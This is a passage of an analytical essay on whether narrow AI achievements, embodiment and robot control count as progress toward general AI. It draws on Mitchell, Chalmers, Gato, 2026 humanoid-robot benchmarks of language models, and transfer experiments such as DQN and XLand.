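In Mitchell's version, the fallacy is to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, explains this as the idea that progress in one domain is ultimately progress toward domain-general AI. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3.

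Mitchell also explains why narrow successes are misleading. Neural networks are prone to shortcut learning, in which they pick up statistical associations in the training data that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields might learn to detect grass. It would score well on similar photographs but fail to recognize a cow on a beach. According to both Dreyfus and Mitchell, such systems lack common sense. Mitchell takes this to include infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causality, objects and other agents, along with the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies.

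GPT-3 now looks like a poor example of narrow skill. It led to later language models, built on much the same principle, that do a far wider range of work than any earlier kind of AI. Even in 2021, GPT-3 could attempt many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for, while Deep Blue could only play chess. A rule that dismisses both as narrow ignores this difference in range, which is the best evidence for telling them apart.

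Mitchell's account also allows that machines could learn some common sense from sensory data. Knowledge of space and objects is a large part of what LeCun and his colleagues want machines to learn from video. If a system acquired that knowledge and could use it in unfamiliar situations, it would overcome part of the obstacle Mitchell describes. A high score on a driving test wouldn't establish this, since the system might have used shortcuts.

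Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that AI systems don't advance along a single scale, but they reject any sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many of these, and no neutral way to weight them. A driving program therefore has a little generality, along a few of a huge number of dimensions, and its success is no reason to expect ability along the others.

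Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to failures. An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics of AI, including Mitchell, have taken such errors as a sign that the system doesn't understand what it sees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They are right about isolated errors, but their argument doesn't apply to the broader weakness of a system that fails whenever its surroundings change.

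### The argument from modules

Neither Dreyfus nor Mitchell explains why a driving program in particular couldn't develop into something more. The participants in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* came closer to an explanation. Their remarks are scattered over several comments, but with one unstated step filled in they make a reasonable argument:

1. A specific task demands only so much modeling of the world.
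2. Engineers will not build in much more than the task demands.
3. Each ability outside the task will therefore need a module of its own.
4. Having a module for driving does not make it easier to build one for conversation.
5. So a car could drive perfectly without bringing its makers any closer to general intelligence.

The commenter who talked about modules imagined a machine with separate modules for driving, walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar. These would be enough until someone needed to talk to the machine. Its engineers would then have to write a "Turing-complete conversation module", presumably one that could pass the Turing test, and the self-driving car would not help them write it.

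The commenter who claimed that a task needs limited modeling contrasted driving programs with AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that would work in almost any environment because it considers every program the universe might be running. Driving doesn't require modeling this general. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A driving program has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the curb, but it can do this without modeling why the pedestrian is crying.

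*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can pursue either of two goals, one easier if a traffic light usually changes within ten seconds and the other easier if it usually doesn't. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to reach, which reveals what it expects the light to do. With enough choices of this kind, an observer can estimate the probabilities.

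The original proof assumed that the agent could observe the complete state of its environment, which no car can do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption. Its proof needs only goals made of two subgoals, so it also shows that somewhat less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct the model.

The theorem supports the first step of the modules argument, since it implies only that agents able to achieve many different goals must have a model of their environment. It doesn't imply that a car that only has to reach an address safely must model much. The model is also limited to the agent's own environment, so even a perfect model of traffic might contain nothing about algebra.

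### Brains made of modules, and tasks embedded in the world

One participant in the 2012 exchange replied that human intelligence evolved in exactly this way, as a fish brain "with lots of modules haphazardly attached", and that there is no evidence that general intelligence is anything more. Another thought engineers could copy the method by adding a module for each new problem and a supervisory module to arbitrate between them, and cited Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. There is some support for this in psychology. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Howard Gardner, who argues that people are predisposed to various specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanisms for processing information.

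If these people are right, a collection of modules can be generally intelligent, and a driving module might be part of it. Driving could be a tenth of the job if ten modules are enough, but it would hardly count if ten thousand are needed, and nobody in the exchange suggested a number. The reply also doesn't address the claim that a driving module is no help with conversation. Most of the difficulty might lie in the supervisor, since Brooks could not get more than about a dozen behaviors to work together. A skeptic added that evolution doesn't work the way engineers do, and that it took three million years.

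Another reply is that driving takes place in a complex world, which is a good objection to the idea that it demands a fixed amount of modeling. A company that competes for passengers has a reason to keep giving its cars new goals, and by the theorem, a car that pursues enough different goals well must have an accurate model of its environment. But a skeptic suggested that the company could more simply track passengers' smartphones, which could reveal where they want to go next without giving the car any understanding of people. A complex world gives engineers a reason to build broader systems, but they can instead add one special-purpose feature after another.

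### Superhuman perception and steep graphs

The modules argument implies that a machine could become far better than people at a sensory task without becoming more general. In October 2014, machines were getting better at building precise three-dimensional models of a place within milliseconds and recognizing the objects in it. That month, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a post in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thought this technology might suddenly far exceed human ability "without a corresponding level of progress toward what people are calling AGI".

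This view is plausible. Laser scanners measure distance much more precisely than eyes do, and no one thinks they have minds. Bostrom's chapter mentions that digital minds could have powerful dedicated software, comparable to the human visual system, for fields where people must rely on slow general reasoning. Superhuman perception is about as likely to appear if AGI is far away as if it is near, so it is weak evidence about how close AGI is. But recognizing objects is harder when they are unfamiliar or half hidden, and a machine that could reliably work out what an unknown tool was for would be more interesting than one that measured it to the millimeter.

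In 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point about rates of improvement. The user called the graph of how quickly DeepMind's program AlphaStar improved at the video game StarCraft II amazing, but said it was no evidence of rapid progress toward AGI because it showed one system getting better at one task. AlphaStar could not work out the basics of the game by trial and error, and got stuck using its construction units to attack the enemy. It had to imitate a large collection of human games before practicing for what the user put at 60,000 years of play.

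The slope of such a graph measures speed, not breadth. The user then asked what a similar graph would show for MuZero, another DeepMind program, which played chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari games. It would give modest evidence of progress toward a general method, because the same learning method worked for all 60 games. Each resulting player was still narrow, since MuZero needed separate training for each game and no single trained network could play them all.

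### One network for 604 tasks

The hardest case for the modules argument is Gato, a single neural network that DeepMind described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, converting all the data, including words, images, button presses and the torques on a robot's joints, into one format, sequences of small units called tokens. Gato, which is similar to the networks behind language models, learned to predict the tokens it was supposed to produce. It uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every task, and the context determines whether it produces a sentence or moves an arm.

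The 2012 commenter named stacking small objects and talking as abilities that would need separate modules. Gato does both without a separate module for either, though its conversation is far from passing the Turing test. So the third step of the argument is false as a general claim about how engineers must build such systems.

This doesn't show that stacking blocks helped Gato to talk. Its makers trained it on examples of both, and one network could store both skills without either helping the other. Training might have produced something like separate modules inside the network. To find out whether block stacking helped, researchers would have to train a second copy without the block-stacking data and compare its conversation with the original's. If the second copy talked worse, the skills were helping each other, and if it talked better, they were competing for the network's capacity.

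The user who discussed AlphaStar suspected that the skills were competing. As far as the user knew, Gato was worse at everything than systems trained for one or a few tasks, which made it "anti-general". That is too sweeping. Gato succeeded 78% of the time on average on a test that involves stacking five different sets of objects. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a later DeepMind model that controls several kinds of robot arm, and reports that it did about as well on this test as both Gato and a specialist system, although it could also do many other tasks. But *RoboCat* also tested a much smaller version, with 364 million weights, and concluded that a generalist needs enough capacity to learn many tasks together, at least for the harder simulated ones. This is expected if the skills are mostly separate, though skills that overlap a good deal would also need some extra capacity.

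Whether Gato is a step toward generality also depends on how generality is defined. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's standard, Gato is more general than a chess program because it achieves more goals in more environments. Someone who thinks generality means learning new things easily, as the AI researcher François Chollet does, would want to see how easily Gato learns a task beyond the 604 it was trained on.

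### What would refute the view

No machine could refute the first-step fallacy, because it is a point about inference. If a driving program did one day develop into an AGI, its first trip around the block still wouldn't have guaranteed that. But Dreyfus also made claims that a machine could refute. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked his claim that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots now play table tennis, so the claim was wrong, at least as Papert reported it. But a robot that only plays table tennis is extremely narrow, so Dreyfus could be wrong about ping-pong and still be right about the first-step fallacy.

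The modules argument is easier to test because it implies that learning one sensory task won't make an unrelated ability easier to acquire. Researchers could train one copy of a network to drive and another, for just as long, on something irrelevant. They could then teach both to assemble furniture from a diagram and count how many examples each needed. If the network trained to drive needed half as many, and the same thing happened with several other unrelated abilities, the claim that a driving module is no help elsewhere would be false.

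Some experiments test whether training on games improves a model's performance on other tasks. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that trial-and-error training on simple visual games such as Snake improved a model's answers to mathematical questions, whereas supervised training on Snake made them worse. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains copies of the same small language model on games, mathematics or code and then compares them on identical reasoning problems. Gains on other tasks after game training count against the claim that what a system learns in a game is useless outside it. They are weaker evidence about a driving program trained from scratch, because the language models could already reason to some extent and the games may only have taught them to use that ability better.

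The view becomes impossible to refute if its defenders decide what counts as narrow only after seeing the result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore. To avoid this, a skeptic has to say beforehand which abilities lie outside the system's training. This is easy for a self-driving car, because almost all abilities do. It is much harder for a network trained on hundreds of tasks, or on a large part of the internet, because the skeptic can always suspect, often correctly, that the training data contained something similar.

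## The view that general ability comes first and perception can be added

Companies built the broadest AI systems of the 2020s by training networks mainly on text, and most of those systems could write essays before they could interpret images. Some people expect AGI to arrive in the same order, with engineers adding cameras and arms to a system that is already general. They find a skillful robot interesting mainly if the system controlling it was general beforehand.

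Philosophers have long argued about whether anything without senses could think. Experiments can test whether a system that learned from text can then use a body, and most of the useful ones date from 2026.

### A thinker without senses

Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image. According to a popular modern argument related to this idea, language models don't genuinely think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues against the premise that thought requires senses, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. The thesis is that, necessarily, anything that thinks a thought at time t was able to sense at t or earlier. Chalmers counts input from the environment, sensory experience, or a picture-like mental representation as sensing, which makes the thesis easier to satisfy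 and therefore harder to refute.

Because the thesis is about necessity, a single possible exception would refute it. Chalmers proposes the pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created fully formed in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. This floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers also imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs, which starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

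The argument that such a thing is possible has four steps:

1. Whatever seems conceivable at first is possible, unless something defeats the appearance.
2. A pure thinker seems conceivable.
3. Nothing known about minds defeats this.
4. Pure thinkers are therefore possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

The third step needs the most argument. Various theories tie thought to the senses, the environment, tools, the body or movement. Chalmers distinguishes a weak form of each theory, which covers some thoughts, from a strong form, which covers all of them. Only the strong forms would rule out a pure thinker, and the evidence favors the weak ones. The concept of red probably depends on what red looks like, but there is little reason to think that the concept of two depends on anything sensory. Even if all human thinking turned out to rely on a hidden process that requires senses, Chalmers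 argues, a Martian or a machine that met every other condition for thinking would still be thinking, or doing something just as good.

A pure thinker, with no senses, could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and could speculate that something outside it was causing its thoughts. It could not fully grasp redness, loudness or walking, and it might know space only as a mathematical structure. It arguably could not think about water or Barack Obama in the ordinary way, because it would have no connection to either. Language would fill some of these gaps. Chalmers describes a "pure thinker/talker", which also receives and produces text. It could come to think about Obama much as people do who have only read about him, though it would still know redness only through descriptions.

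The first step of the argument is lenient, because people can conceive of many machines that turn out to be impossible once somebody works out the details. Chalmers says that his quick arguments are far from conclusive. Some thinkers may also be possible in principle but impossible to build. Chalmers thinks a person born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think, and the same might be true of any machine that has to learn. A pure thinker wouldn't count as AGI under the usual definitions, since nobody could give it a task or receive its answer. The thinker/talker is the relevant case for AI, and its knowledge of the world comes from people who have senses.

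Chalmers also gives some evidence from real systems. The text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the version that also took images got similar scores on exams. Models that have only read about colors arrange them internally in nearly the same way as models that have been shown pictures. Chalmers concludes that sensing should not improve a powerful model's answers to written questions, as long as a model without senses gets the same information. That condition is hard to meet for physical knowledge that nobody has put into words.

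### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between those of Chalmers and Brooks. They agree with Harnad that symbols need a connection to something outside them, but deny that the connection requires a body.

Their definitions do a lot of the work. Embodiment, for them, is presence in physical space. An agent is anything that continually senses an environment and acts in it, so a program that reads and edits files on a server can be an agent. A system is intelligent if it has four properties, which Ma and Narayanan distilled from five published definitions of intelligence. They ask whether each property needs grounding or a body:

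- Motivation needs grounding. A system that only manipulates symbols has no basis for ranking one state above another, so the ranking has to come from outside, for instance from a user who sets a goal.
- Prediction needs neither. Language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns.
- Understanding causes needs grounding, because an agent has to act and observe what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it can be digital.
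- Learning from experience needs a ranking of states and a method for reaching better ones. Programs without bodies have become superhuman at chess and Go by trial and error.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. Their argument for grounding is incomplete. They argue that the four properties together are enough for intelligence, but this doesn't show that every intelligent system must have them. Their only support for that further claim is the remark that prediction alone would satisfy none of the five definitions. Their argument about bodies is stronger. If the four properties are enough, and something without a body could have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body. An opponent has to propose a fifth property or deny that a digital agent could have enough of one of the four.

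The more promising option is to deny it. Ma and Narayanan illustrate their case with an imaginary language model that has to earn a set amount of money online. It sells small pieces of software, tracks which products pay best and writes its own tools. A cooperative human verifies its identity and gets it past bot detection, but contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan say that an optimal version of this agent could complete arbitrarily complex tasks as well as the human could. They mostly assume this rather than show it, and their example includes only computer work. They accept that physical intuition may need a body in practice, but answer that an agent in a digital environment can be intelligent without that intuition.

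Ma and Narayanan's disagreement with Fellous and colleagues, who think general intelligence needs embodiment, is partly about what "embodiment" means. Ma and Narayanan don't count a simulated body, so an agent that learns to walk in a physics simulator is embodied only under Fellous and colleagues' definition. Ma and Narayanan differ more substantially from Chalmers, whose pure thinker has no environment to act in and would not meet their conditions. Chalmers is writing about thinking, while they are writing about getting things done, which is what definitions of AGI are mostly about.

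Ma and Narayanan expect that AI will probably become intelligent through embodiment first, because a sufficiently rich and consistent digital environment would be hard to create. They support the claim that bodies are optional, but not the claim that general ability will come before perception. Their forecast already looks doubtful. The internet, compilers and proof checkers already existed for other purposes, and language models have become far more capable with them than any robot is in a kitchen.

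### Where definitions of AGI put the body

Whether perception and movement are optional depends on how AGI is defined. *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 Google DeepMind paper that proposed a scale of non-physical performance, holds that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. It leaves open whether a system needs a body to learn some cognitive skills. On its scale, the best language models of the time were "emerging" AGI, one level below "competent".

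*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. Visual processing and auditory processing are two of the ten, but moving a body earns no points, so a robot's ability to see a cup counts toward AGI while its ability to pick the cup up doesn't.

A newer definition, from Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), is harder to apply. It defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. The definition is neutral about what the system is made of, so it doesn't mention a body. But "any domain" presumably includes physical work such as plumbing, and Bakshi lists symbol grounding among 23 things any general intelligence would need. Under this definition, a system that can't fold laundry today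 could still qualify if it could learn to.

Wozniak's coffee test requires a body, but its only criterion for passing is making a cup of coffee. Wang Xingxing, the head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has suggested a more precise threshold for robots. He says a robot should complete 80% of its assigned tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments, from spoken or written commands alone (TechRadar, *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*).

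Suppose a robot learns to load a washing machine. By a standard like Wozniak's or Wang's, it has acquired a small part of AGI itself. By the DeepMind standard, it has acquired nothing that AGI requires, and its success is evidence of progress only if the method that taught it would also work for mental tasks. Under the 2025 definition, learning to recognize a wet sock in a heap might add to its vision score, but learning to grip the sock would not. People who agree about what the robot did and why can therefore still disagree about whether it shows progress toward AGI.

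Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, and LeCun had an exchange of this kind in July 2026. Wilson held that AI had already surpassed AGI in the ordinary sense on problems that people solve on paper. LeCun held that no robot was as smart as a house cat. Both can be right, because problems on paper don't test a cat's physical skills. LeCun's comparison counts against Wilson's claim only if cats have some mental ability that AGI needs and these problems don't test, such as predicting what will happen in an unfamiliar room. LeCun's work on world models assumes that such an ability exists. Putting language models in control of robots is one way to test whether they have it.

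### Language models in charge of robots

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model advertised mainly for using computers. *The Economist*, in a December 2026 article that the Hindustan Times carried, reported that Astra was not designed to interact with the physical world, but this did not seem to matter once it had a robot to control and video from the robot's point of view. When connected to a robotic arm, it could teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge.

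Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap arm, some paintbrushes and a reference image. He posted a film of the impressive result, which took five iterations. The film is weak evidence of reliability because an employee of the developer chose to post it. It is more interesting that Astra specified the exact positions of the gripper, since earlier language models had usually given high-level instructions to a separate robot model, which worked out the movements.

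*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a much better test, run in November. The firm gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Some of the ten tasks required an answer and then a precise movement, such as playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or making the winning move on a chessboard. Others were chores or light industrial work, such as loading a dishwasher, watering plants and fitting a part onto a cart.

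For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then scored it on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details. The model started each one from a copy of those files. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in 41.

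Success varied widely between tasks. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus and cart tasks, and every model walked to its goal every time without disturbing any packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the nine models together got five dishes into the rack, and none ever managed to leave an item of laundry in the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the main problem was grasping. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. When Artificial Analysis introduced a fragile dish and told the models it was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

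### What the models were handed

A separate controller kept the humanoid balanced. Such help affects the results so much that a success rate means little unless readers know what help was given. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from July, gave language models several levels of control over the same robots. Nvidia tested the first Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated handling tasks, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (*OpenAI 解散機械人團隊*, 2026). *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put Astra in charge of a real G1 in a kitchen it had never seen.

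| Test | What the model decided | Help it received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues, humanoid | How to move the joints | No ready-made movements | No model ever stood the robot up |
| Berman and colleagues, arm | Each movement of the gripper | The simulator waited for every command | 0% to 5.5% of tasks |
| Nvidia | How to complete handling tasks | A continuing session in OpenAI's coding tool | 74.8% of tasks |
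| Artificial Analysis | What code to run on the humanoid | A balance controller and five practice episodes | 61% for the best model |
| Huh and colleagues | Which skill to use, and where | Ready-made skills and a spatial memory of the room | Two household chores completed |

The models and tasks differ from row to row, so the table can't show how much each kind of help improved performance. Berman and colleagues measured this in one case, by giving models a cursor that could report which object was at a chosen point in the camera image and how far away it was. On ten tasks with the arm, the cursor raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the best at controlling the arm of the models they tested, from 6% to 32%. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, the organization Robocurve kept Astra the same and improved only its control software. Astra then stood three bottles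 upright in all ten attempts, up from five of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

The software connecting a model to a robot may therefore explain a failure, or much of a success. HomeBody's success is mostly evidence of planning and memory. Astra chose among five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, while a gaming laptop calculated how the arm should move, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* (2026). The robot stood still while Astra planned, and the demonstrations covered only two chores in one laboratory kitchen. Still, the system had to work out which cartons had gone bad and remember where it had seen a person's medicine. Brooks's Herbert could not have done the same with soda cans.

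Nvidia's result is more direct evidence that a general model can compete with purpose-trained ones. Nobody had fine-tuned Astra on robot data, yet it scored higher than the best specialized model on the leaderboard, which scored 51.0%, although Nvidia did not run the two side by side. In Nvidia's own runs, the vision-language-action model π0.5 scored 28.0%. But Astra used about $36 of computation per completed task. A cheaper way of running it succeeded 66.3% of the time but took over 18 seconds per decision, whereas the specialized models took only milliseconds. That delay is acceptable when a robot is deciding how to pick up a cup, but too long when it has to react to the cup falling.

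Astra's results on RoboDojo, another set of 42 simulated tasks, show that the ability it brought with it helped more with reasoning than with precise movement. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled at tasks that called for "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number. It struggled with precise work like inserting tubes into a rack, where specialized models were better. Astra briefly had the highest average because enough of the tasks suited its strengths, and a couple more tests of precision might have put another model first.

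### Reversing the inference

Brooks hoped that skill in the physical world would lead to general intelligence. These experiments instead start with a system that already has broad abilities and use physical tasks to test how far those abilities extend.

A movement can be much stronger evidence of general ability when the robot's model wasn't trained specifically to perform it. Some humanoids perform kung fu after practicing the routine a huge number of times in simulation. *The Economist* reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, because the robot is repeating a routine and can't adapt to an unexpected curb. Engineers who train a robot for a routine will probably succeed whether or not their method is general, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Narrow training is a much poorer explanation when a model built to write and program can also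 steer a robot arm. That success is much more likely if the model's abilities carry over to new kinds of work than if they don't, so the ratio is well above 1.

The ratio would be lower if the training data contained more robotics than people assume. The internet has plenty of robot code, and Berman and colleagues point out that classic exercises such as balancing a pendulum appear often in the text that models learn from. They therefore invented a game in which the model has to keep a ball in the air with pinball flippers. Newer models made good progress when they could write a control program and revise it after each failure, but all of them did badly when they had to choose every flipper movement themselves. The models mostly carried over the ability to program and to learn from mistakes.

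A test of the same knowledge in two forms is less favorable to this view. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models into six everyday situations, once as written hypotheticals and once as controllers of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The experimenters designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these numbers don't predict how often this would happen in a home. But the model still knew what not to hand a toddler. It failed to connect that knowledge to what was in front of the robot, which is the kind of failure that people who stress grounding would expect.

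General models have become much better at controlling the humanoid. In the Artificial Analysis test, which gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Claude Fable rose from 29.1 to 57.5 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. If these gains came from general improvement, they are good evidence that physical skill follows from general ability. However, Astra's success in September gave every developer an obvious reason to start training its models on robot tasks, and gains from such training would show only that the training works.

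Some people in the industry have changed their minds. In August, Wang thought robotics could take a decade to have a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT. After Astra, Wang said it might come within one or two years, and that a general model such as a future GPT-7 could solve the problem directly. OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. Early in the year it had believed that robotics should build on video models, a plan closer to LeCun's, but it said it had since found that general models could be applied to robots directly. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, as unwire.hk notes, so the reorganization is weaker evidence than OpenAI's explanation suggests.

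### The Riemann hypothesis and the laundry

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, which did most of the work toward the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Four days later, Artificial Analysis published its humanoid results. Three of the nine models it tested were versions of Claude, and they put away no laundry in 30 attempts.

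Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for more than 150 years, while a child can load a washing machine. A system that could do this mathematics but not that chore counts heavily against Brooks's claim about the order of work. If reasoning had to rest on a machine's own ability to sense and act, such a system should have been close to impossible. On the view that general ability comes first, it is roughly what we would expect partway to general AI.

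People who think bodies matter can reasonably reply that, if Moravec's paradox is right, machines should master abstract reasoning while still struggling with simple physical tasks such as handling socks. Mathematics also requires no access to the world, so even Chalmers's pure thinker could prove theorems. It suits machines unusually well because the relevant knowledge is written down and a proof checker can supply endless feedback, as it did for AlphaProof. Robots have no comparable checker to identify why a wet shirt slipped from their grip.

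This reply explains the gap, but those who give it concede that a machine can reach the highest level of abstract work without a body. The remaining dispute is over whether mathematics is typical of mental work or a special case. Medicine, law and management depend more than number theory does on unwritten facts and on feedback that comes late or never. If language models stall in such fields while robots that learn from experience don't, the proof will look like a sign of extraordinary but specialized ability.

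The proof also doesn't show that perception will be easy to add. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told *The Economist* that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, the intelligence to chain them into complex tasks will already be available. He may be right, and the kitchen experiment at Stanford supports his view, but robots still lack that reliable dexterity. Part of the problem is hardware, because a general model can't use touch data that the robot's hand doesn't supply. People can find a single grain of sand by touch, and Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says that robot hands can't match their sensitivity.

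## Whether skill learned in games and robots transfers to new situations

The language models that controlled robots in 2026 had learned a great deal before anyone connected them to a camera. Most systems that act from sensory data start with much less knowledge and become skillful by practicing a task or copying people who can do it. That skill counts as progress toward general AI only if some of it transfers, meaning the system performs better or learns faster on a new task because of what it learned on earlier ones. Researchers first studied transfer closely in video games, where they can change the situation by editing a few lines of code.

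### Learning Atari from the screen

In 2015 DeepMind described in *Nature* a program called DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play games for the Atari 2600 console. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the score, and nobody told it the rules. For each situation s and joystick action a, it estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future score it can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterward. After each move it corrects the estimate:

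Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r is the number of points the move earned, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. The bracket compares the old estimate with what the program has just learned, and α sets how far to correct the estimate. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Moving the paddle under the ball earns no points immediately, but it leads to situations in which the ball knocks out bricks. Over many games, the corrections work backward step by step from the bricks, raising the estimated value of the paddle movement that made hitting them possible.

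There are far too many possible screens to store their values in a table, so DQN used a neural network that took in the last four frames and output a value for each action. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the difference between the value it predicted for an action and the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action.

DeepMind trained DQN on 49 games, using the same network design and settings for each. DQN got more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points. Many people took the overall result as a sign of generality because the same program had learned boxing, pinball and car racing without modification, whereas engineers put a lot of knowledge about chess into a chess computer.

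DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each Atari game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of play. The network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong, even though both games use a paddle and a ball. The learning method was fairly general, as MuZero's was later, but the skills it produced did not transfer between games.

### Breakout with the paddle moved

*Schema Networks*, a 2017 paper from the AI company Vicarious, reported a harsher test. Researchers trained A3C, a DeepMind successor to DQN, until it played Breakout well, then made small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle slightly higher or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. The agent's scores collapsed, although a person who knows Breakout would hardly need to adjust.

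Vicarious's own system learned rules about objects and their neighbors, such as that a ball changes direction when it touches a paddle. It planned by working backward from the reward. Because the rules were about paddles, not places on the screen, they still held when the paddle moved, and the system could still play without retraining. The comparison favored Vicarious because its system received a list of objects instead of having to find them in the pixels. But A3C also did badly when it was given information about the objects.

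The failure is strong evidence that the trained agent had not learned how balls bounce. An agent that had would play almost as well with a higher paddle, while one that had memorized which movement to make for each screen would fail. The failure is weaker evidence about the learning method, because A3C had practiced on a single layout and its training never rewarded it for learning anything that would still work after a change.

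### More tasks and more worlds

One obvious remedy is to train on a greater variety of tasks. DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, kept a few others out of its training, and later gave it demonstrations of each. The earlier training helped Gato with some of these new tasks, but it helped little with an Atari boxing game, even though Gato had already learned dozens of other Atari games.

In 2021 DeepMind went much further with XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. The agents saw the worlds in first person and received a description of their goal. Each agent in the final generation had trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind then tested the agents on games kept out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. Unlike DQN, a single agent played all of them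 without further training. The agents scored points in every automatically generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. When an agent had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until it met the goal, and then stopped.

LessWrong users disagreed about how general this was. One skeptic pointed out that every world had the same physics, so only the layout and the goal were new. The goals were also limited to simple logical combinations of statements such as one object being near another. The user who had posted DeepMind's announcement replied that humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws. The skeptic reasonably answered that an agent gets credit for handling novelty only to the extent that the test was new, and the physics had stayed the same through billions of training steps. People also have to learn a lot of physics that isn't in their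 genes, as a Bronze Age blacksmith did with metals.

Some tasks that DeepMind's researchers wrote by hand support the skeptic's view. In one, the agent had to build a ramp to reach an object across a chasm. The agents fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a pit without an exit, and the agents behaved as if such pits did not exist. They could sometimes build one ramp, but they failed when they had to build several in a row.

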